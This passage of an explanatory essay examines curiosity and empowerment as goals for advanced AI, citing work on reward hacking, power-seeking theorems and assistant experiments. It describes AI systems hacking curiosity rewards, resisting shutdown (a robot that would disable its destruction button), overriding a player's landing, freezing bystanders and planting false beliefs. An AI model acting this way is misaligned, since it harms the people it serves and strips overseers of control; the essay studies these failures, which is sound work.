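Penalizing the agent for ignorance as well as rewarding it for learning is a neater idea, but it would give the agent a reason to sit in a dark room. Each new observation would reduce the agent's reward by the number of bits it adds to the description of the whole history. The agent would lose a million bits when the encrypted stream arrived and regain slightly less when it learned the key, for a net loss of 356 bits, so it would have no incentive to build the machine. It would gain most by keeping its history short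 and simple, which it could do in a dark room. Schmidhuber avoids this problem by making both compressors encode the same history, but that also lets the agent gain reward from the encryption trick.

The remaining option is to add other goals. Schmidhuber's framework allows this, because the agent's total reward can be the sum of an external reward and the curiosity reward. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give each. If curing a patient earns 1,000 points and saving a bit earns one, an encryption machine that reveals one key a second earns the agent as many points as curing almost a thousand patients a second.

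*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which treats television-watching as reward hacking, describes a way to keep curiosity from becoming an end in itself. The agent's bonus depends on the change in its prediction error, not on the error itself. Suppose the error is 1 in a corridor and 5 in front of a television. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 4 points when it turns to the television, gets nothing while it watches, and loses 4 points when it turns back to the corridor. Over a long life the bonuses nearly cancel, so they can guide exploration without changing which behaviour is best overall. The agent's values still come entirely from the external reward, so if that reward is bad, better exploration will help the agent pursue something bad.

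### Musk's argument from interest

On 17 April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk promises his ChatGPT rival "unlikely to annihilate humans"*). He compared this with the way people try to protect chimpanzees (ForkLog, *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT*). That July, he said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined (Fortune, 2023). NBC San Diego reports that he preferred this approach over explicitly programming morality into an AI, which he said would require judgement calls.

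He made the same argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview", 2026), he said that developers should build in curiosity so that AI sees human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. He expects a superintelligence to treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance instead of ruling them. In an interview released on 1 December 2026, he also suggested that an AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to a second Huxiu account with the same title (2026). That goal rests on a value premise about people that doesn't follow from curiosity.

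According to the argument from interest, a curious AI will keep people because it keeps what is interesting, and people are interesting. The strength of this argument depends on what "interesting" means. It also depends on what "keeps" means, since most people hope to be free and doing well as well as alive.

Suppose first that "interesting" means high in Shannon entropy. Someone typing English produces about five letters a second, and each carries roughly one bit given the letters before it. A screen of static with a million independent black or white dots, changing 50 times a second, produces 50 million bits a second. By this measure the screen is as interesting as ten million typists, and an AI with the goal of maximizing entropy would fill the world with static. If it kept people at all, it would have them toss coins rather than live their ordinary, partly predictable lives.

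If "interesting" means "offering learning progress", people do better, but only for a time. If an AI learned half of what remained to be learned about humanity each year, about a thousandth would be left after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. A defender can answer that people would renew the AI's interest by producing new music, discoveries and quarrels. But an AI that learned much faster than people create would spend most of its time waiting, and it might find more to learn from a society of other AIs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that what brings progress for a human learner need not bring it for an artificial one.

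Learning progress doesn't require people to be free or happy either. Scientists learn about fruit flies by breeding mutants, and an AI studying grief would need grieving people. Some of the research wouldn't need living people, because the AI could work from libraries, genomes and brain scans. The AI could also learn exactly what people value without valuing it itself.

### Cream in coffee

When Musk compares humanity with moons and asteroids, he seems to mean that people and their works have a rich structure, which rock and static both lack, rather than that they are random or easy to learn. Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure this kind of structure in a simulated cup of coffee. Cream on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are not. The cup's entropy rises throughout the mixing.

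Their simulation is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program picks a pair of neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them. The researchers estimated entropy from the compressed file size of the full picture. To measure what they call apparent complexity, they first averaged over small squares, which removes random detail and leaves the large shapes, then sorted the averages into a few shades and compressed the result. Entropy kept rising as the liquids mixed, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. The peak in complexity was roughly proportional to the grid's width, and the time taken to reach it was proportional to the number of particles.

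In another version, each particle of cream wandered independently and several could share a cell. Complexity first appeared to rise and fall in this version too, but the pattern came from cells that flickered between two shades. When Aaronson and colleagues corrected for this, the peak almost vanished, as their mathematics predicted, while the version with swaps kept its peak. They haven't proved that complexity must rise when particles get in each other's way, and they acknowledge that their measure relies on human perceptions of complexity.

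A stricter measure, sophistication, avoids the blurring by splitting the shortest description of an object into a patterned part and a random part and counting only the patterned part. But anything a short program produces using random numbers almost certainly scores low, so Aaronson and colleagues consider the measure irrelevant to coffee cups and other physical systems. If the universe started out simple and follows simple laws, people may also score low.

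Apparent complexity fits Musk's claim much better, because a blurred picture of a city still shows streets and parks, while a blurred picture of static is plain grey. But it describes only a single moment, so if someone pauses the coffee simulation at its peak, the picture stays at maximum complexity forever.

| What the AI watches | Shannon entropy of the next picture | Learning progress | Apparent complexity |
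|---|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | none | none | very low |
| Static | very high | none | very low |
| An encrypted stream, before the key arrives | looks very high | very large once the key arrives | very low |
| A living city | moderate | large at first, then smaller | high |
| A photograph of that city | none after the first look | small and brief | high |

An AI that wanted only apparent complexity would have no reason to prefer the city to the photograph. It might preserve people as a museum preserves butterflies, and a rainforest without people might serve its goal just as well. The outcome also depends on how coarsely the AI averages over detail. If it averages over squares a kilometre wide, its measure of complexity will register cities but not the individual people in them.

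### The best case for a curious AI

The claim is more persuasive as an argument about prudence. An AI starting its investigations can't know which questions it will care about in a thousand years. Earth holds the results of about four billion years of evolution, and nobody could rerun it to recover what was lost. Keeping the planet would also take few resources, since it intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Interfering with people would spoil some of the evidence, just as disturbing wild animals can spoil a biologist's study of their behavior. So a patient AI that wanted broad understanding would have a good instrumental reason not to destroy humanity early on.

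A curious AI would have a reason to preserve people because it could learn from them, but that reason would weaken as it learned more, and it would protect people only as far as they were useful to study. That may be very little protection. People find chimpanzees fascinating, yet have experimented on them in laboratories and cleared their forests for timber and farmland, and the species is endangered. Even in a well-run reserve, the wardens set the boundaries. A curious AI would protect people reliably only if it also cared what happened to them, and then the protection would come mostly from that care, not from its curiosity.

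### Compression as evidence

Compression is very strong evidence of a pattern in data. If someone chooses a compressor before seeing the results of fair coin tosses, the chance that it shortens them by k bits or more is at most one in 2ᵏ. A saving of 20 bits would happen by luck no more than once in a million tries, so a learner that saves 5,300 bits on a record of coin tosses can be sure that the coin is biased. The bits in the model have to be counted too, because otherwise a learner could hide the data inside the model. The test works equally well for a law of nature and for a million encrypted 1s, so it gives an AI no reason to look for one rather than the other.

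Learning progress also helps an agent decide where to look next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber asked how likely a learner is to make another breakthrough on data it has already partly compressed. Under two of their three assumptions about what data the world contains, the chance falls exponentially as the learner allows its models to grow more complex without another breakthrough. After 10 bits of added complexity without progress, the chance is about one in a thousand, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs matter much less. Under the third assumption, which penalises slow programs, there is almost no chance of further progress. Simulations of three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trends.

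If an AI helping chemists look for a new antibiotic had curiosity as its goal, it would probably spend the next week on the experiments that had most recently taught it something. The chemists would still have to tell it that they wanted an antibiotic and not a nerve agent, because it could learn just as much chemistry from either.

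## Empowerment as a goal for an AI

The chemists had to name a goal because a curious AI would study whatever it could learn the most from. They could instead ask for an AI that gives them more options and lets them choose. Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can choose, and some researchers propose it as the main goal for advanced AI. The proposal is attractive because nobody would have to write down what people value.

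### Control, measured in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors pick up later. The actions are the message and the world is the noisy line. In symbols,

E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)],

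where A is a sequence of actions and S is the state that results. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state beforehand, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows what the agent did. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions.

Suppose a person can walk into any of eight cells. If they choose at random, the entropy of the outcome, H(S), is 3 bits. Their choice determines the cell, so H(S|A) is zero and their empowerment is 3 bits. Now suppose they land in one of the eight cells at random, whatever they choose. The outcome still has 3 bits of entropy, but knowing their choice does not reduce it, so their empowerment is zero. Causal path entropy would not reflect this loss of control, because it counts varied futures whoever causes them. If the person lands in the cell they chose half the time and in any of the eight at random the other half, their empowerment is 0.78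 bits, about a quarter of the full amount.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. A person who could reach any of eight cells has 3 bits of empowerment, even if they never leave the first one. Empowerment also depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent, so *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the two together.

The designer has to decide which results of the agent's actions count. An agent designed to maximize its influence over what it sees could get plenty by sitting in front of a mirror, so later researchers often measure influence over the state of the world instead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still includes a "sensor" in the formula to select which parts of that state the agent tries to control.

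### Ten lamps and a hospital door

A patient with switches for ten lamps can produce 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits of empowerment. The choice of whether to leave the hospital gives a patient only 1 bit, but most people would give up the lamps to keep that choice. If a hospital locked the door and gave the patient switches for two lamps instead, it would raise the patient's empowerment from 1 bit to 2.

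Power in the everyday sense depends on what the choices are about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, makes acting on one's own values central to its definition. In one of its examples, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about it. If the AI's judgement of the forest replaces hers in the draft, she has lost some say over what goes out in her name. Her empowerment, measured in bits, may be unchanged, because she could still have typed and sent any text she liked.

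An AI that maximised empowerment could make this mistake on a large scale. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a case with exact figures. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. A robot can either help or get in the way:

- It can block all four goals and let the person flip any of seven useless switches. With seven switches and the option of leaving them alone, the person has eight choices at each step, or 512 possible histories. That is 9 bits.
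- It can freeze the switches and open the way to every goal. The person can then reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories and 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would block the goals. Adding more switches or more time widens the gap without limit.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, made the boldest case for empowerment in a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. His argument runs as follows:

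- Almost every long-term goal is easier to achieve with more options, including health, money, knowledge and influence.
- So a plan that maximises someone's options is close to the best plan for whatever that person wants in the long run.
- So a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. It only has to empower people.

Cannell borrows the first step partly from Klyubin and his colleagues, who observed that sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. He adds that values change, so an AI that learned today's values in detail would make errors that grew with every century. He thinks options are a safer target because they would still be useful to people whose values had changed.

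The proposal would also avoid the problem of Clara's lunch, in which a robot could not tell from her behaviour whether she valued soup or cake more. An AI whose goal was to empower Clara could put both within reach and let her choose.

Cannell thinks an altruistic AI would be no harder to build than a selfish one. A selfish AI would predict the future, estimate how many options it would have there, and plan accordingly. An altruistic AI would do the same with somebody else's options. He argues that most technical objections to the altruistic machine apply equally to the selfish one. He admits that both machines would begin by gathering knowledge and resources, so people might not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour until it was too late.

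### When most goals favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved theorems that give a precise form to the claim that options help with most goals. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over a range of possible goals.

The theorems can be illustrated by a robot at a fork. The left path leads to one room, and the right path leads to a hall with three rooms. The robot will stay for ever in whichever room it enters, and its goal gives each of the four rooms a different value. The four values can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. In 18 of them the best room is on the right, so three-quarters of these goals favour turning right. More generally, if the possibilities on one side contain a copy of those on the other, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the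 larger side as favour the smaller. A switched-off machine stays in one state, so most goals of this kind also favour staying on.

The result depends on several conditions, including how patient the robot is. Suppose that the rooms' values are random numbers between 0 and 1, that reaching a room on the right takes one extra step, and that the robot multiplies a room's value by γ for each extra step. The chance that it prefers the right is then 0.75γ, which is 68 per cent if γ is 0.9 but only 38 per cent if γ is 0.5.

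The argument also requires the goals to be about where the robot ends up. Suppose the room on the left has three buttons that do nothing, and goals can be about which button the robot presses. Each side then offers three possible histories, and neither has the advantage.

"Most goals" here means most rearrangements, with each counted equally. Training does not make every goal equally likely, as the debate about counting arguments showed. If developers reward a robot for entering the left-hand room, it may well go left, no matter how many other goals would have sent it right.

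The original theorems also assume an agent that always finds the best plan. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that many less capable decision-makers have the same tendency, if changing their settings could redirect them towards any of the outcomes. Turner has since cautioned against treating theorems about optimal policies as predictions about trained networks.

Under these conditions, the theorems support the first step of Cannell's argument. But each of the 24 robots in the example ends in a room with no options left. The 18 that turn right pass through the hall because it leads to the room they want. A robot whose final goal was to have options would stay in the hall instead.

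### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who also criticised the free-energy principle, made the same point about people. In a comment under Cannell's essay, he wrote that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI with empowerment as its objective would want different things for them than they want. He developed this argument in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. If people want friendship, beauty, love and kittens, and want power as a means to these things, an AI that cared only about their power would help them gain it but oppose them when they wanted to "cash in" that power for the things themselves.

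Suppose Rosa's choices double with every £50 she has. Dinner with friends costs £50, so it reduces her empowerment by 1 bit. An AI that wanted her to have as many options as possible tomorrow would prefer her to stay at home, and to be the sort of person who likes staying at home. Charlie Steiner, another critic, compared such reshaping to rivers that all run into the same ocean. An AI that reshaped people for maximum power would turn them all into the same thing, whether they started out as ordinary humans, sadists or paperclip maximisers.

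Cannell partly agrees. He replied that an evening with friends often converts financial power into social power, but he accepted that some pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, do trade options for enjoyment. An AI that only empowered people would always choose the options over the enjoyment. He would therefore have the AI learn people's short-term wants from data and use empowerment for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He thinks short-term wants are much easier to learn than long-term ones.

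He also maintains that for someone patient enough, maximising options is equivalent to maximising long-term values. That is true of the early part of a plan but not of the whole. If a patient woman has 10,000 evenings ahead of her, her best plan might be to save during the first 1,000 and spend the other 9,000 enjoying what she saved for. An AI that maximised her options would support the saving but oppose the spending. With more patience she might save for longer, but she would still be saving for something she meant to enjoy later.

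Cannell suggested an AI that maximises people's empowerment in 2048 and doesn't care how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this deadline would leave the AI with no reason to stop people spending their power, but said it could still have a reason to change them before then. He imagines a system of automatic contracts that manages cooperation better than trust and friendship do. If people would be more powerful without feelings of friendship, an AI that was good at maximising power might remove those feelings, which he would consider a terrible loss. Cannell answered that the AI would need a conservative idea of who "humanity" is, which would stop it changing people very much. That seems right, but this idea of humanity would have to specify which changes would stop people being themselves, and so would have to include most of what people value.

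Byrnes suspects that the empowerment part will be unnecessary once the AI has learned enough about what people want. An AI that wanted people to flourish could work out for itself that giving them options would usually help.

The disagreement is sharpest over people who want to give up all their options. One commenter asked what the AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell thinks any well-aligned AI would prevent this, because nearly everyone who wants to die would rather have their suffering removed. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia, and considered it the right choice in some situations. They disagree about what is good for a person, and counting options can't settle that.

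### Assistants that don't know the goal

Researchers have tested empowerment on assistants with more modest jobs. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues described an early attempt in *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment". Channel capacity takes too long to calculate in most settings, so they used a substitute based on how varied the final states were when the person acted at random. They believed they were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. Their assistant could not do better than one that already knew the person's goal, but it could help where the goal was hard to infer.

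In one test, the researchers had an AI co-pilot help a player land a spacecraft in a game. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out a failure that the researchers had reported. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to many places, unlike one that has landed.

Cannell attributed this to a poor setting and a short horizon. If the game included fuel that could run out and years of life after the landing, a safe landing would leave the player with more options than a crash. The commenter replied that choosing the horizon is a hard problem. If it is too short, the co-pilot won't land, and if it is too long, the AI never lets anyone spend money. An experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell describes, shows how much the horizon matters. Their assistant's reward increased with the number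 of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. With a long enough horizon, the assistant opened a door for the leader and moved aside so that the leader could reach a prize at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel to keep the leader out of a place with few exits.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the calculation more practical in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant learns to predict future states both with and without knowing what the person has just done, and its reward is high when knowing the action changes the prediction a lot. Suppose a woman pushes a door, and the assistant puts the probability that she will be in the next room at 0.8 if it knows about the push and 0.4 if it doesn't. The push has doubled the probability, which is worth 1 bit. If the door is locked, pushing it makes no difference and the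 assistant gets no reward, so it has a reason to unlock the door. But it would have the same reason to connect her to a board of useless switches, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their own example counts against this whole line of work wherever people can control more things than they care about.

### Helping one person at another's expense

These assistants each served one person, but in a shared space one person's options can limit another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in simulated grids of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved to a new cell whenever it was reached. An assistant learned to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it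 would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They measured empowerment as the information that actions actually carried over the next three steps, not the theoretical maximum.

They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
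|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in various ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. In the last row, the assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment maximiser already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

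Empowerment therefore did fairly well in the comparison. For the two weaker assistants, the choice of objective made no clear difference, and for the two stronger ones, empowerment did much less harm. But even without any ill will, it still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts.

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective in 106 layouts where the assistant had been harming the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and note that the method does not determine the right weights.

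Cannell would have the AI empower humanity as a whole, and perhaps animals too, but acknowledges that combining the empowerment of many individuals may require some solution to how societies make decisions. Byrnes doubts that the concept applies to animals, and says he has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to give a pet turtle the most power.

### Counting goals that people can reach

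Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have developed a measure that deals with several of these problems. It replaces the information that a person's actions carry with the goals that the person could attain. In the version that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from a list of axioms, a person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)ᶻ,

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. C(g) is the probability that they would reach goal g if they tried, reduced a little for any delay, and z is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of reaching any of eight goals has 3 bits, as in the eight cells. With z = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth nothing, though it has 1 bit of empowerment.

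The probabilities depend on the real person, who makes mistakes. Channel capacity does not account for this, which leads to absurd results. Cannell notes that some string of characters would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by that measure anyone with a keyboard already has the money. In a more ordinary case, if Clara values soup more than cake at lunch but gives in to any cake she can see, putting both in front of her does not help her get what she values.

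In Heitzig and Potham's model, an assistant should limit the number of options it offers. Suppose that a diner is about seven times as likely to choose the dish she wants as any other dish. With six dishes on the menu, she gets the one she wants 60 per cent of the time, and her power, as the model measures it, is 1.09 bits. With twenty dishes, the chance falls to 28 per cent and her power to 0.65 bits. Her empowerment, however, rises from 2.6 bits to 4.3, because it is calculated as if she made no mistakes.

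The assistant should also sometimes check an order before carrying it out. If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces C by 1 per cent, asking for confirmation once raises C from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

Attainment also matters when an interface stops doing what people expect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface that correctly delivers either of two goals nine times in ten. If someone swaps the two outcomes and the user keeps acting as before, the result still carries 0.9 bits of information about the user's goal, but the user never gets what they want. A commenter under Cannell's essay imagined an AI putting a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of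 the universe. The person would have enormous control as measured in bits but no way to use it.

Channel capacity and a score based on attainable goals often agree in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the control was useless. The two measures ranked pairs of situations the same way about 80% of the time.

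In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of their measure in a small grid world. A locked door stood between a simulated human and the cell the human wanted to reach. The robot did not know which cell that was, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Opening the door helped with nearly every goal, so this robot, unlike the one that hovered over the landing site, did not have to choose between keeping options open and letting the person finish. The 2026 paper reports no new experiments, so nobody yet knows how the measure would work in a large world with real people.

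Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. The more useful it considered itself, the less likely it would be to allow even a pause. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals.

Combining several people's power requires a value judgement as well. The 2026 paper uses the formula

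P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−xI),

where the sum is over people and a larger x gives more protection to those with least power. With x = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options can't be made up by any gain to one other person who also has two. But it can be made up by giving two such people more than four options each. With x = 2 it would take four of them. The axioms leave x open, so somebody has to decide how many people's gains can justify leaving one person with no choice.

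Someone also has to judge which goals to count. If each pattern of the patient's ten lamps counts as a goal, the lamps are worth 10 bits on this measure too, and the hospital door is worth 1. The sum weights every goal equally, so putting the door first would require a view about what matters to patients. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could weight the goals by how likely people are to have them, and update the weights as it learns. That would probably work better, but the AI would again need to learn what people want.

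### Helping before the goal is known

Empowerment is most useful to an assistant that has to act before it knows what someone is trying to do. Imagine a hotel porter who sees a guest crossing the courtyard and has time to unlock only one door. The side gate leads to the garden, and the main door leads to the bar, the lift and the car park. If all four destinations are equally likely, the main door is the right choice three times in four. A robot porter that maximised the guest's options would also unlock the main door, without needing to know anything about the guest.

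If the guest says a friend is waiting in the garden, the porter should open the side gate, even though it leads only there. A robot that valued her options for their own sake would still open the main door, because it leads to more places. If she reached the garden anyway, the robot would have a reason to interrupt her conversation to remind her of other options, such as going to the bar.
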